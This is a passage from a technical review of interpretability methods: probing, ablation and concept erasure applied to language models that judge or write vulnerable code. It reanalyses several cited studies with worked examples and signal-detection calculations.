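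More recently, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the features behind a probe's score from those behind the model's output. Their probes detected toxic language and true statements. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding its input. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both, and counted how often the most probable next token changed.

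| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truth | Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trace only | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Output trace only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both traces | 38% | 67% | 78% | 17% |

In Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predictions. Removing the output-only features changed every prediction but moved the score by only 0.7. So a large part of what the probe detected had no effect on the next token.

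The result for truth is less clear. Removing probe-only features changed a quarter of Gemma's predictions. In Llama it changed none, but it also did not lower the probe's score, so that result is uninformative. The features common to both traces also affected the output, so a probe's score can mix information the model uses with information it does not.

The design makes a clean separation likely, because Palit and colleagues defined the probe-only features as those that their tracing method had not linked to the output. The removals confirm that the tracing was roughly right. They did not remove random sets of the same size, so some of the 100% could be general damage. The prompts also gave the model little reason to use the concept. One example quotes a toxic message in a harassment report and lets the model continue the sentence. Asking the model whether the message was toxic would be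 a harder test. The equivalent for code would be asking whether the code is secure.

Steering also cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that models' activations distinguish vulnerable from secure code more accurately than prompting does. Its steering method builds on these representations and raised the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9%. Like other steering results, this is evidence only that changing the activations is sufficient to make the code more secure.

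### Ablating the probe's direction

Researchers usually then project out the probe's direction while the model runs. They conclude that the model needs the information if performance falls sharply, and that it does not if performance hardly changes. Both conclusions assume that the projection removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation.

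The experiments used artificial tasks in which the correct answer is always known. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply the current position is nested. In a third task, it tracks the order of three objects as it reads instructions to rearrange them. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on these tasks, along with other kinds of models, such as Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

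The new probes recovered the original accuracy. In a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In a Mamba model on the parity task, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Jiang repeated the check on 15 combinations of model and task, with four training runs each, and the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 runs.

Jiang explains this with a layer that has two entries, both of which hold the same yes-or-no answer *y*:

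$$h = (y,\ y)$$

Suppose the probe reads the first entry. Projecting that entry out leaves *h′* = (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry with perfect accuracy. The effect on the model depends on which entry the later layers use.

| Entry that later layers use | New probe | Model's performance | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Perfect | Collapses | The model needs *y* |
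| Second | Perfect | Unchanged | The model does not need *y* |

The second conclusion is false, because the model relies on *y* and takes it from the other entry. The first conclusion is true here, but the experiment shows only that the later layers depend on the first entry. In a real model, the deleted direction would probably also carry other information, such as whether the function uses a database, and losing that could cause the same collapse.

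The example also depends on the probe having settled on one entry. A probe that gave both entries equal weight would have the direction (1, 1)/√2, and projecting that out would delete both copies:

$$h' = (y, y) - \sqrt{2}\,y \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 0)$$

So a single projection can remove everything in principle. Training a new probe reveals whether it has done so in practice.

Large drops arguably deserve more weight than Jiang gives them, because a new probe can learn to read the surviving copy, whereas the model's later layers are fixed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) makes a related objection to earlier critiques, which showed that a model could learn to use leftover information after further training. The question for interpretability is what the model already uses. On this view, a large drop is good evidence that the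 model needs the direction, provided that ablating random directions does much less damage. It is still weak evidence about which information in the direction matters.

The same defence does not apply to a near-zero drop. On the parity and rearrangement tasks, deleting the probe's direction reduced the performance of Jiang's small models by between 0% and 4.9%. A researcher with only these figures would have reported that the models hardly use information that their activations represent almost perfectly.

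Jiang also describes three technical errors that can produce a misleading drop.

- The probe and the ablation may act on different vectors. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the running residual stream separately, so software that saves only the second records the stream from one layer earlier. In Pythia, a family of open transformers, the last vector that a common software setting returns has already gone through a final rescaling step.
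- The direction may contain almost no variation. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back divides each one by that entry's standard deviation. This gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random direction, so the 0.02% drop from deleting it was meaningless.
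- The "best" layer may be a tie. On the bracket task, probes reached 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. Some training runs of the small Mamba model picked layer 2, where the ablation cost 12% to 14% of performance, and others picked layer 3, where it cost nothing. Averaging the two would look like random variation between models.

Even when one layer has the most accurate probe, ablation may do the most damage at another. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M on the bracket task and tested every layer. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. Yan and Yao's results for attention heads show a similar mismatch in code writing. A layer-by-layer probe curve like the one in *DeepGuard* is therefore a poor guide to where ablation would have the largest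 effect.

### Erasing every direction a probe can find

If one projection leaves the information readable, the researcher can keep going. The standard procedure is iterative nullspace projection:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer and train a linear probe to predict the property, for example whether a query joins strings.
2. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
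4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance on data that it has not seen.

The procedure yields directions *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, at right angles to one another, which together span a subspace. Deleting the subspace means subtracting the part of the activation along each of them:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot w_i)\,w_i$$

In the two-entry example, the first round removes one copy of *y* and the second round removes the other. The model then fails regardless of which copy it was using.

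Amnesic probing, which Jiang credits to Elazar and colleagues (2021), applies this erasure while the model runs and measures how its behaviour changes. Jiang adds a comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension, because deleting dozens of arbitrary directions can do damage by itself. The effect is a relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

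On a task where guessing gives 50%, a model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 64% has a relative drop of 34/48, or 0.71. A drop of 1 means the model does no better than guessing.

On the parity and rearrangement tasks, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, but erasing the subspace produced relative drops of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Erasing random subspaces of the same size produced drops of at most 4%. Jiang then repeated the test on two models that had been pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on the tasks.

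| Model and task | Probe before | Probe after | Drop, probe subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results are strong evidence that both models depend on the erased subspace. The bracket results are harder to interpret, especially for Pythia, where the procedure used its full allowance of 256 directions. That is a third of the layer, and deleting that many directions at random also destroyed much of the model's ability.

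The erasure was also incomplete, since the probes fell to chance (0.5 on the parity task and about 0.09 on the bracket task) in only 4 of the 16 runs. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of full erasure. The drops also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Another weakness is that the random subspaces matched the erased ones in dimension but not necessarily in variance, so deleting them may have removed less. Jiang matched variance in the single-direction tests, where deleting random directions caused a drop of at most 0.004. Using the same control for whole subspaces would make the result more convincing.

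Iterative nullspace projection removes only information that a linear probe can detect. In one Mamba run on the parity task, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 projections, practically chance, yet the model still solved the task. Everything after the edited layer depends on that layer's output, so the output must still have contained the answer, or the means to compute it, in a form that linear probes could not detect. Erasing nonlinear information is harder. Jiang cites earlier work that blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier and found that another could still recover the property.

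Jiang ablated models of up to 410 million parameters layer by layer, and the erasure tests stopped at 160 million. The tasks have exact answers that depend on simple counts or states. Vulnerability is a much less precise property, and these experiments produced no comparable result for it.

### Erasing only the intended information

A large drop after erasure could also come from deleting information that merely correlates with the target property, and this becomes more likely with each extra direction erased. Canby and colleagues therefore propose scoring an intervention on completeness (how thoroughly it removes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties).

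They estimate both with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the erasure. For a property with *k* possible values, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(P_{\text{after}},\, U)$$

Here *P*after is the validation probe's prediction after the erasure, *U* gives every value the same probability, and δ is the total variation distance between them. For a yes-or-no property, δ is just the difference in the probability of "yes". Selectivity compares the predictions for some other property before and after:

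$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(P'_{\text{after}},\, P'_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where *m* is the largest change possible.

Suppose a researcher erases the property "this query joins strings", and a validation probe still gives it a probability of 0.8. That is 0.3 away from 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The erasure also lowers the probability that the program uses a database from 0.9 to 0.7. The largest possible fall was 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, here 0.53. It is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly even though it is perfectly selective.

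They tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun next to the blank, "keys", is singular or plural. At the last layer, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep used the same classifiers but pushed the activations towards the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, instead of erasing the property. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

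Part of this gap may come from the validation probes. Canby and colleagues point out that an English sentence can have a plural subject instead of a singular one, but not a subject with no number. Erasure therefore creates activations that match no real sentence, and a probe trained on real sentences may give unpredictable results on them. Jiang's check avoids this problem by training a new probe on the erased activations, which tests whether the information is still recoverable. A validation probe more closely resembles the model's later layers, which were also trained only on natural activations, so reporting both results shows more of what the erasure did.

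None of the methods was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep did better in the last three. If erasure is more complete at some layers, a sweep over layers can peak there even if the model uses the information equally at every layer. Reporting completeness and selectivity at each layer would reveal this. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also on grammatical properties.

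Selectivity would be especially important for code security. If most of the fixes in the training pairs add a check, the probe will partly detect checks, and erasing its directions could damage the model's handling of `if` statements in general. A researcher could measure selectivity with validation probes for program length, the presence of conditions and the use of a database. To reduce the risk, they could also train on pairs whose fixes remove or replace code as well as pairs whose fixes add it.

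The stopping rule for erasure would also need to change. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, a probe on single C programs started at an AUROC of only 0.648, so it could fall to chance after a few projections while the vulnerable version still scored higher than its fix in most pairs. The researcher should therefore keep erasing until the probe is at chance and a new direction, fitted to the erased activations, ranks held-out pairs correctly no more than half the time.

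## Removing parts of a model that judges code

In May 2026, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann of Lund University published ablations of Gemma-2-2b as it judged C and C++ functions. They concluded that the model mainly detects signs that code is safe, and labels code vulnerable when it detects none. The ablations severely damaged the model's ability to catch vulnerable code, but the results fit the researchers' conclusion poorly, and part of the damage looks like a shift towards answering "safe".

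### Ablating layers, neurons and a head

The study used 472 functions covering nine CWEs from PrimeVul, a large dataset of functions from open-source projects. Al Atiiq and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using its largest weight and its entropy (how evenly the weights are spread). They ranked the heads by comparing this concentration between functions that the model had correctly classified as vulnerable and functions that it had correctly classified as safe. The top five heads all scored between −0.41 and −0.49, where a negative score means that attention was more concentrated on safe code. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors".

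The researchers ranked neurons in layers 6, 7, 10 and 11 by how much more active each was on vulnerable code than on safe code. The most selective neurons were in layer 7, and the researchers chose the top 20 from that layer, about 0.2% of its neurons.

They then replaced the output of each of the four layers with its mean, and separately zeroed individual attention heads and the 20 neurons. The table shows the share of functions the model still judged correctly.

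| Part removed | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% | 76.4% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% | 75.7% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% | 48.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% | 82.3% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% | 85.9% |

Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the 20 neurons carry much of the evidence of a vulnerability and that layer 11 combines such evidence into a verdict. They also describe the model as having a "safety default", because most ablations left accuracy on safe code high.

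### What always answering "safe" would score

The intact model scores 100% because Al Atiiq and colleagues tested only functions that it had already judged correctly. An ablation therefore could not raise the score, and if an ablation corrected some of the model's mistakes on other functions, the experiment would not have detected the corrections.

The table gives no counts, but it contains enough information to infer them. If *x* is the share of vulnerable functions in the test, the layer 6 results require

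$$27.7x + 94.6(1 - x) = 76.4$$

so *x* is about 0.272. With at most 472 functions in total, no more than about 130 were vulnerable. The paper's text gives the layer 11 result more precisely, as 6.02%, and 83 is the only number in that range that can produce this figure, as 5/83. The overall scores then imply about 222 safe functions, or 305 functions altogether. These counts reproduce every percentage in the table to within 0.1 points. They are an inference, not figures that the paper reports.

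A model that called all 305 functions safe would score 222/305, or 72.8%. The next table compares each ablation with that baseline, assuming every wrong answer was the opposite label.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions called vulnerable (of 83) | Safe functions called vulnerable (of 222) | All "vulnerable" answers | Correct answers compared with always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 83 | +83 |
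| Layer 6 | 23 | 12 | 35 | +11 |
| Layer 7 | 16 | 82 | 98 | −66 |
| Layer 10 | 16 | 7 | 23 | +9 |
| Layer 11 | 5 | 78 | 83 | −73 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 42 | 13 | 55 | +29 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 51 | 11 | 62 | +40 |

Ablating layer 6 or layer 10 left the model with an overall accuracy of about 76%, only slightly better than a program that always prints "safe". Without this comparison, that accuracy would look respectable.

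Ablating layer 11 produced the study's most striking result, which the "safety default" does not explain. The ablated model gave 83 "vulnerable" answers, as many as before, but 78 of them were about functions it had previously judged safe. Random guessing does not explain the result either, because about 23 of 83 random "vulnerable" answers would have been about vulnerable functions, compared with 5 of the model's answers.

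The ablated model may have responded to some property that is more common in the safe functions. Alternatively, it may often have produced neither label and been scored as wrong, in which case the ablation mostly broke its ability to answer. Measuring the combined probability of the two labels would help distinguish these explanations. The same problem arises at layer 7, where 82 of the 98 "vulnerable" answers were wrong.

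### Detectors that give one answer

Intact models also default to the same answer regardless of the code, and common measures can give them good scores for it. *AEGIS* (2026) calculates the score for labeling every function vulnerable in a PrimeVul test set of 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 patched versions. This catches every vulnerability and gives an F1 score of 0.67, where F1 combines the share of vulnerabilities caught with the share of warnings that are correct. It is useless in practice because it also flags every safe function.

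On the same kind of test, *VulTriage* (2026) found that two trained detectors, CodeBERT and LineVul, called almost everything vulnerable and did not judge both versions correctly in any pair. A version of UniXcoder tended to call code safe and got only 4 pairs right. Larger models also favor one answer, as *TREAT* (2025) found with two models that are now old. Gemini-2.5-Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B rarely answered "vulnerable" and so missed many vulnerabilities.

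Testing an ablated model on pairs of vulnerable and patched code makes a collapse easy to recognise. If the ablation shifts the model towards "safe", it will call both versions safe in pairs it previously judged correctly. If the ablation makes the model confuse the two, it will reverse more pairs, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched one vulnerable.

### Lost knowledge or a shifted threshold

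An ablated model may miss vulnerabilities because it can no longer distinguish them from safe code, or because it now needs stronger evidence before it answers "vulnerable". Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used it to study how language models decide whether an action is warranted. Applied to vulnerability detection, let *H* be the share of vulnerable functions that the model calls vulnerable, and *F* the share of safe functions that it calls vulnerable. Then

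$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the model separates the two classes. The criterion *c* measures which answer it favours. Here a positive *c* means that it leans towards "safe".

For layer 10, *H* is 19.3% and *F* is 3.2%, so *d′* = −0.87 + 1.86 = 0.99 and *c* = 1.36. The next table applies the formulas to the inferred counts for the four ablations that left accuracy on safe code high. The last column shows the accuracy that a model with the same sensitivity would have on each class if it favoured neither answer, assuming that the evidence for both classes follows normal curves of equal width.

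| Part removed | *d′* | *c* | Vulnerable functions correct | Either class correct if *c* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 27.7% | 69% |
| Layer 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 19.3% | 69% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 50.6% | 79% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 61.5% | 83% |

Without layer 10, the model caught only a fifth of the vulnerable functions but could still distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones moderately well. Much of its apparent inability to detect vulnerabilities came from a bias towards answering "safe".

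A shift in the criterion cannot be the whole explanation. If an ablation had only made every function look safer by the same amount, all 222 safe functions would still have been judged safe, but the judgments of between 7 and 13 of them changed in these four ablations. The model's ability to separate the classes must also have fallen, or at least become noisier. The size of that fall is unknown because the test included only functions the intact model had judged correctly, which gave it a perfect score that even a small random disturbance would reduce.

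The choice of mean may have contributed to the shift. If the layer means came from the same 305 functions, 73% of which were safe, inserting them would push the model towards "safe". But zeroing the neurons and the head produced a similar shift, so the choice of mean cannot explain every row.

Dong and colleagues provide evidence that interventions inside a model can shift the criterion alone. They asked models whether using a tool would help, such as running a humidifier in a dry room. Steering made the models more willing to say yes. Training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, while training with a random direction of equal length did not have this effect.

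They also asked some questions in reverse, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward the word "No". Ablation experiments on code would benefit from a similar check. If an ablated model answers "no" both when asked whether a function is vulnerable and when asked whether it is safe, the ablation has changed the model's bias toward "no" more than its assessment of the code.

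The most direct test would be to compute AUROC from the logit difference on all 472 functions, before and after each ablation. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it could stay high even if accuracy on vulnerable functions fell sharply, which would mean the model still had the relevant information. If AUROC fell to 0.5, the answer scores would no longer separate the classes.

### The "safety detector" heads

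If the model labels code vulnerable when it finds no signs of safety, removing a head that detects those signs should produce more "vulnerable" answers. Accuracy should fall on safe functions and stay high or rise on vulnerable ones.

Removing head 2 in layer 0 did the opposite. By the inferred counts, 32 of the 83 "vulnerable" answers changed to "safe" and 11 of the 222 "safe" answers changed to "vulnerable", which left 62 "vulnerable" answers. On this evidence, the head makes the model more likely to answer "vulnerable".

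This head ranked fifth, and Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that it attends to the initial tokens, so it may be a poor example of a safety detector. It is the only head in the results table, and the result of removing it contradicts the claim. A fairer test would be to remove head 2 in layer 5, which ranked first and which they describe as recognising safe syntax.

The paper's two explanations also conflict. One is that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it fails to recognise safe patterns. The other, based on the ablations, is that the model defaults to neutral or safe and needs layer 11 to classify code as vulnerable. A model could combine both mechanisms, but the same default cannot explain both sets of results.

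The ranking is weak evidence that these heads signal safety, because it measures only where a head attends. The head's effect also depends on what it copies from there and how later layers use it. A head that attends mostly to a length check could write evidence that the code is safe, information about the variable being checked, or something unrelated to security.

### Function length

Attention could also be more concentrated on safe functions simply because they are shorter. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that when a head's scores stay within fixed limits, its attention becomes more evenly spread as the text grows. Suppose a head scores one token 5 points above all the others. In a function of 80 tokens, that token receives

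$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 79} = 65\%$$

of the attention. In a function of 660 tokens, it receives only 18%, although the head has responded to it in exactly the same way. The short function would show a sharp peak and the long one a much flatter pattern, which is the contrast that Al Atiiq and colleagues describe for their top-ranked head.

In PrimeVul, longer functions are much more likely to be vulnerable. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the dataset's training functions into five groups by length. In the shortest group (fewer than 80 tokens), 0.27% were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest (more than 660 tokens). Ranking functions by length alone gave an AUROC comparable to that of CodeBERT after training on PrimeVul.

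Whether function length explains the head scores depends on which safe functions the Lund study used. If they were ordinary safe functions from PrimeVul, they were probably shorter on average, which would make attention look more concentrated. If they were repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, their length would make attention look less concentrated, because 81.1% of the fixes in PrimeVul's training pairs made the function longer. The study does not account for length in its head ranking or ablation results, or list it as a limitation.

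Likewise, a neuron that is more active on vulnerable functions might be responding to their length, number of loops or number of variables rather than to the vulnerability. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 simple counts of this kind in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. Its F1 score on PrimeVul was 20.3%, nearly matching the 20.7% of the best language model in the study. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach over 90% of the classifier's score.

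They also compared how these counts changed between earlier and later versions of the same functions with how each model's predictions changed. The counts explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, but close to none for two models with about 7 billion parameters. Smaller detectors trained on PrimeVul therefore seem to rely partly on such properties, while the evidence for larger models is weaker. Gemma-2-2b is between them in size, so it has to be tested separately.

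Bian and colleagues offer a way to run one. They lengthened vulnerable functions by inserting comments without words, which left the flaw in place. In one example from the operating system SerenityOS, this was enough to push CodeBERT's estimate above its alarm threshold. Padding a vulnerable function to the length of its fix also splits the difference between the two versions into two parts:

$$\underbrace{s(\text{vulnerable}) - s(\text{fixed})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{s(\text{padded}) - s(\text{fixed})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s(\text{vulnerable}) - s(\text{padded})}_{\text{length}}$$

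Here *s* is the probability that the model gives to "vulnerable". A researcher could measure both parts before and after an ablation, as in this invented example.

| Model | Vulnerable | Padded | Fixed | Content | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Ablated | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

Ablating the component nearly eliminates the effect of length and leaves the effect of content unchanged. The component therefore carried information about length, and removing it makes the model rank this pair correctly.

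### Missing controls and the missing layer

Zeroing 20 neurons made the model miss 41 of the 83 vulnerable functions. This is a large effect for so few neurons, but the study includes no comparison with zeroing 20 other neurons in layer 7. This matters especially because all six ablations in the table reduced accuracy more on vulnerable code than on safe code. If most disturbances push this model towards answering "safe", zeroing random neurons might do so too.

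The layer 0 head is a rough comparison for the 20 neurons. Al Atiiq and colleagues did not choose it for being more active on vulnerable code, yet removing it made the model miss 32 vulnerable functions, only 9 fewer than removing the neurons. A proper control would remove many other sets of 20 layer 7 neurons that contribute about as much to the residual stream as the original 20. The researchers also ranked the neurons and tested the ablations on the same 472 functions, so a test on new functions would show how much of the effect depends on that sample.

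Al Atiiq and colleagues also tried to find the layer where the verdict forms. They averaged the model's activations on safe functions and inserted the average while the model processed vulnerable ones, which they call activation patching. This flipped fewer than 20% of verdicts in layers 0 to 9. The share peaked at over 45% in layer 14, which they describe as the critical layer for the decision.

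Because the inserted vector came only from safe functions, inserting it is closer to steering than to ablation, and it does not show that the model needs layer 14 to recognise vulnerable code. The results table covers ablations of only 4 of the model's 26 layers, and layer 14 is not one of them. The table therefore cannot establish the paper's conclusion that layer 11 is the main bottleneck, since ablating layer 8, 12 or 14 might do just as much damage.

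A third measure, the difference in activations between vulnerable and safe functions, points to a different part of the model. The difference was clear at layer 2, where the interval for the effect size was 1.06 to 1.42, but there was no consistent difference at layer 12, where the interval ran from −1.12 to 1.29. These results are compatible if early layers detect relevant properties, later ones process them and the verdict forms around layer 14. But they would also fit if early layers were detecting length.

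The paper's claim that detection uses only 16% of the model is weaker still. In one example of a buffer overflow, 1,597 of 9,944 internal nodes were active, but this count doesn't show which nodes the model needed. Testing the claim would require ablating the other 8,347 nodes and checking, across many functions, that the model's verdict stayed the same.

### Neurons that detect malicious packages

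*Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) examined a related task in more than one model, using 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages from PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Malicious code is meant to do harm, whereas most vulnerabilities are accidental, so a model may recognise the two differently.

Dao and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and attributed malware detection in each model to a set of MLP neurons. Some facilitated detection and others inhibited it. Amplifying the facilitating neurons while suppressing the inhibiting ones could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the model give nearly the same answer for every package.

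The opposite effects are evidence that the neurons influence the verdict and that the attribution method identified the direction of their influence. They do not clearly show that the neurons are necessary, because amplification is a form of steering and each intervention changed two groups of neurons at once. Suppressing only the facilitating neurons would test whether detection depends on them.

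A shifted threshold could also produce both results. The next table shows a hypothetical detector whose sensitivity stays at 1.9 while its threshold moves. Half of the packages are malicious, as in the study.

| Criterion | Malicious packages flagged | Benign packages flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, leaning towards "benign" | 60% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Neutral | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Strongly towards "benign" | 15% | 0.2% | 57% |

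Moving the criterion to neutral raises accuracy by more than 5 points, while moving it the other way makes nearly every answer "benign" and brings accuracy close to 50%. Neither shift changes how well the detector can tell the packages apart. Dong and colleagues saw this pattern in real models, where shifting the criterion raised accuracy in models that had acted too rarely and lowered it in models that had acted too often. Reporting hits and false alarms separately for each intervention would show whether the malware neurons also affect sensitivity.

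The size and consistency of the effects varied greatly between models, and Dao and colleagues conclude that each model represents malware detection differently in its MLP layers. The layers and neurons found in Gemma-2-2b may therefore have no counterparts in other models, even for the same task.

The number of neurons involved may vary as well. In *SYNAPSE*, Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán (2026) silenced neurons in transformer classifiers. One classifier examined the sequence of requests that a program makes to the operating system and labeled it as normal activity or one of four kinds of malware. The researchers found that the relevant information was spread over broad, overlapping sets of neurons, and that silencing affected some classes more than others.

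This contrasts with the large effect of 20 neurons in the Lund study, but the two studies used different kinds of models, inputs and rankings. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of a linear probe. This ranking may favour neurons the classifier does not use, which would make the information look more widely spread than it is. Running both rankings on the same model, with random neurons as a control, would show how much of the contrast comes from the ranking method.

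## Removing attention heads and locating layers in a model that writes code

The Lund and malware studies tested models that read finished code. Yan and Yao, of George Mason University, looked for the attention heads that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write safe or vulnerable Python. In August 2026 they reported that a probe's accuracy on a head does not predict the effect of removing that head. They then steered the model at the heads with the largest effects, which greatly reduced some weaknesses in its code. They did not have the model write code with a head removed, so their evidence on how removal affects generated programs is indirect.

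### The pairs and the probes

Yan and Yao took coding tasks from four existing collections. For each task, the model wrote ten programs from an ordinary prompt and ten from a prompt with instructions to include a particular vulnerability. The researchers labelled the programs with CodeQL and matched them into 9,342 pairs of one safe and one vulnerable program.

| Weakness | Typical flaw | Same-prompt pairs | Mixed pairs | Test tasks |
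|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Opening a file whose name the user chose | 1,344 | 1,813 | 70 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Putting a user's text into a web page unescaped | 1,723 | 2,229 | 51 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Running a user's text as Python | 400 | 467 | 51 |
| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | Switching off the check on a website's identity | 393 | 251 | 51 |
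| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Loading data in a format that can run code | 400 | 322 | 51 |

Yan and Yao used same-prompt pairs, in which both programs came from the ordinary prompt, to derive the probes and the steering directions. They used mixed pairs, in which the vulnerable program came from the prompt that asked for a flaw, only when removing heads. That experiment scores both programs as answers to the ordinary prompt, so a head could also affect the margin through differences other than the flaw between a deliberately flawed program and an ordinary one.

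The probes read activations averaged over every token of a program. At the best layer for each weakness, they classified 71% to 87% of new programs correctly. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four of the weaknesses and was the last layer for certificate validation. Accuracy varied much more for probes on single heads. Probes on 960 of the 1,024 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for certificate validation, but none did for path traversal.

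Because of the averaging, these probes may detect a flaw that the model has already written. For example, `verify=False` turns off the certificate check. Once it is in the text, every later token can attend to it, which may be why so many heads carry the information. A head that influences the choice between `verify=False` and a safe call has to act before the model writes those characters. Training a probe only on activations from before the two programs diverge would better test whether the model represents its choice in advance.

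### Zeroing one head at a time

For each weakness, Yan and Yao took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and zeroed them one at a time at every position of the response. They zeroed each head's output before the model mixes it with the outputs of other heads, which avoids the bug that Huang found in existing code. They then measured the average change in the safe-versus-vulnerable margin.

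The rank correlation between probe accuracy and this change ranged from −0.072 to 0.023 across the five weaknesses, and none was statistically significant. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th of the 256 heads in probe accuracy, depending on the weakness. Heads that favoured safe code and heads that favoured vulnerable code were scattered across the layers instead of clustering around the best probe layer.

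The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yan and Yao calculated them with the signed change. Some heads favour the safe program and others the vulnerable one, and a probe could be accurate on both kinds. In this invented example, the size of the effect follows the probe ranking exactly:

| Place in the probe ranking | Change in margin when zeroed |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.04 |
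| 3 | +0.03 |
| 4 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.01 |

The probe ranking predicts the size of the effect perfectly, yet its rank correlation with the signed change is exactly zero. In the real data, the most influential heads are low in the probe ranking, which counts against such a close relationship, but one head per weakness cannot rule out a weaker one. Recalculating the correlation with absolute changes would settle this.

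Testing only the top quarter of the probe ranking also weakens any correlation between probe accuracy and effect. If the two followed a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.3 over all 1,024 heads, the correlation within the top quarter would be only about 0.15. With 256 heads, the 95% interval around the paper's most extreme correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.05, so it does not rule out a correlation of that size. The ranking is also noisy. For code injection, the validation set held 80 pairs, so each head's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, and many heads probably differ by less than that.

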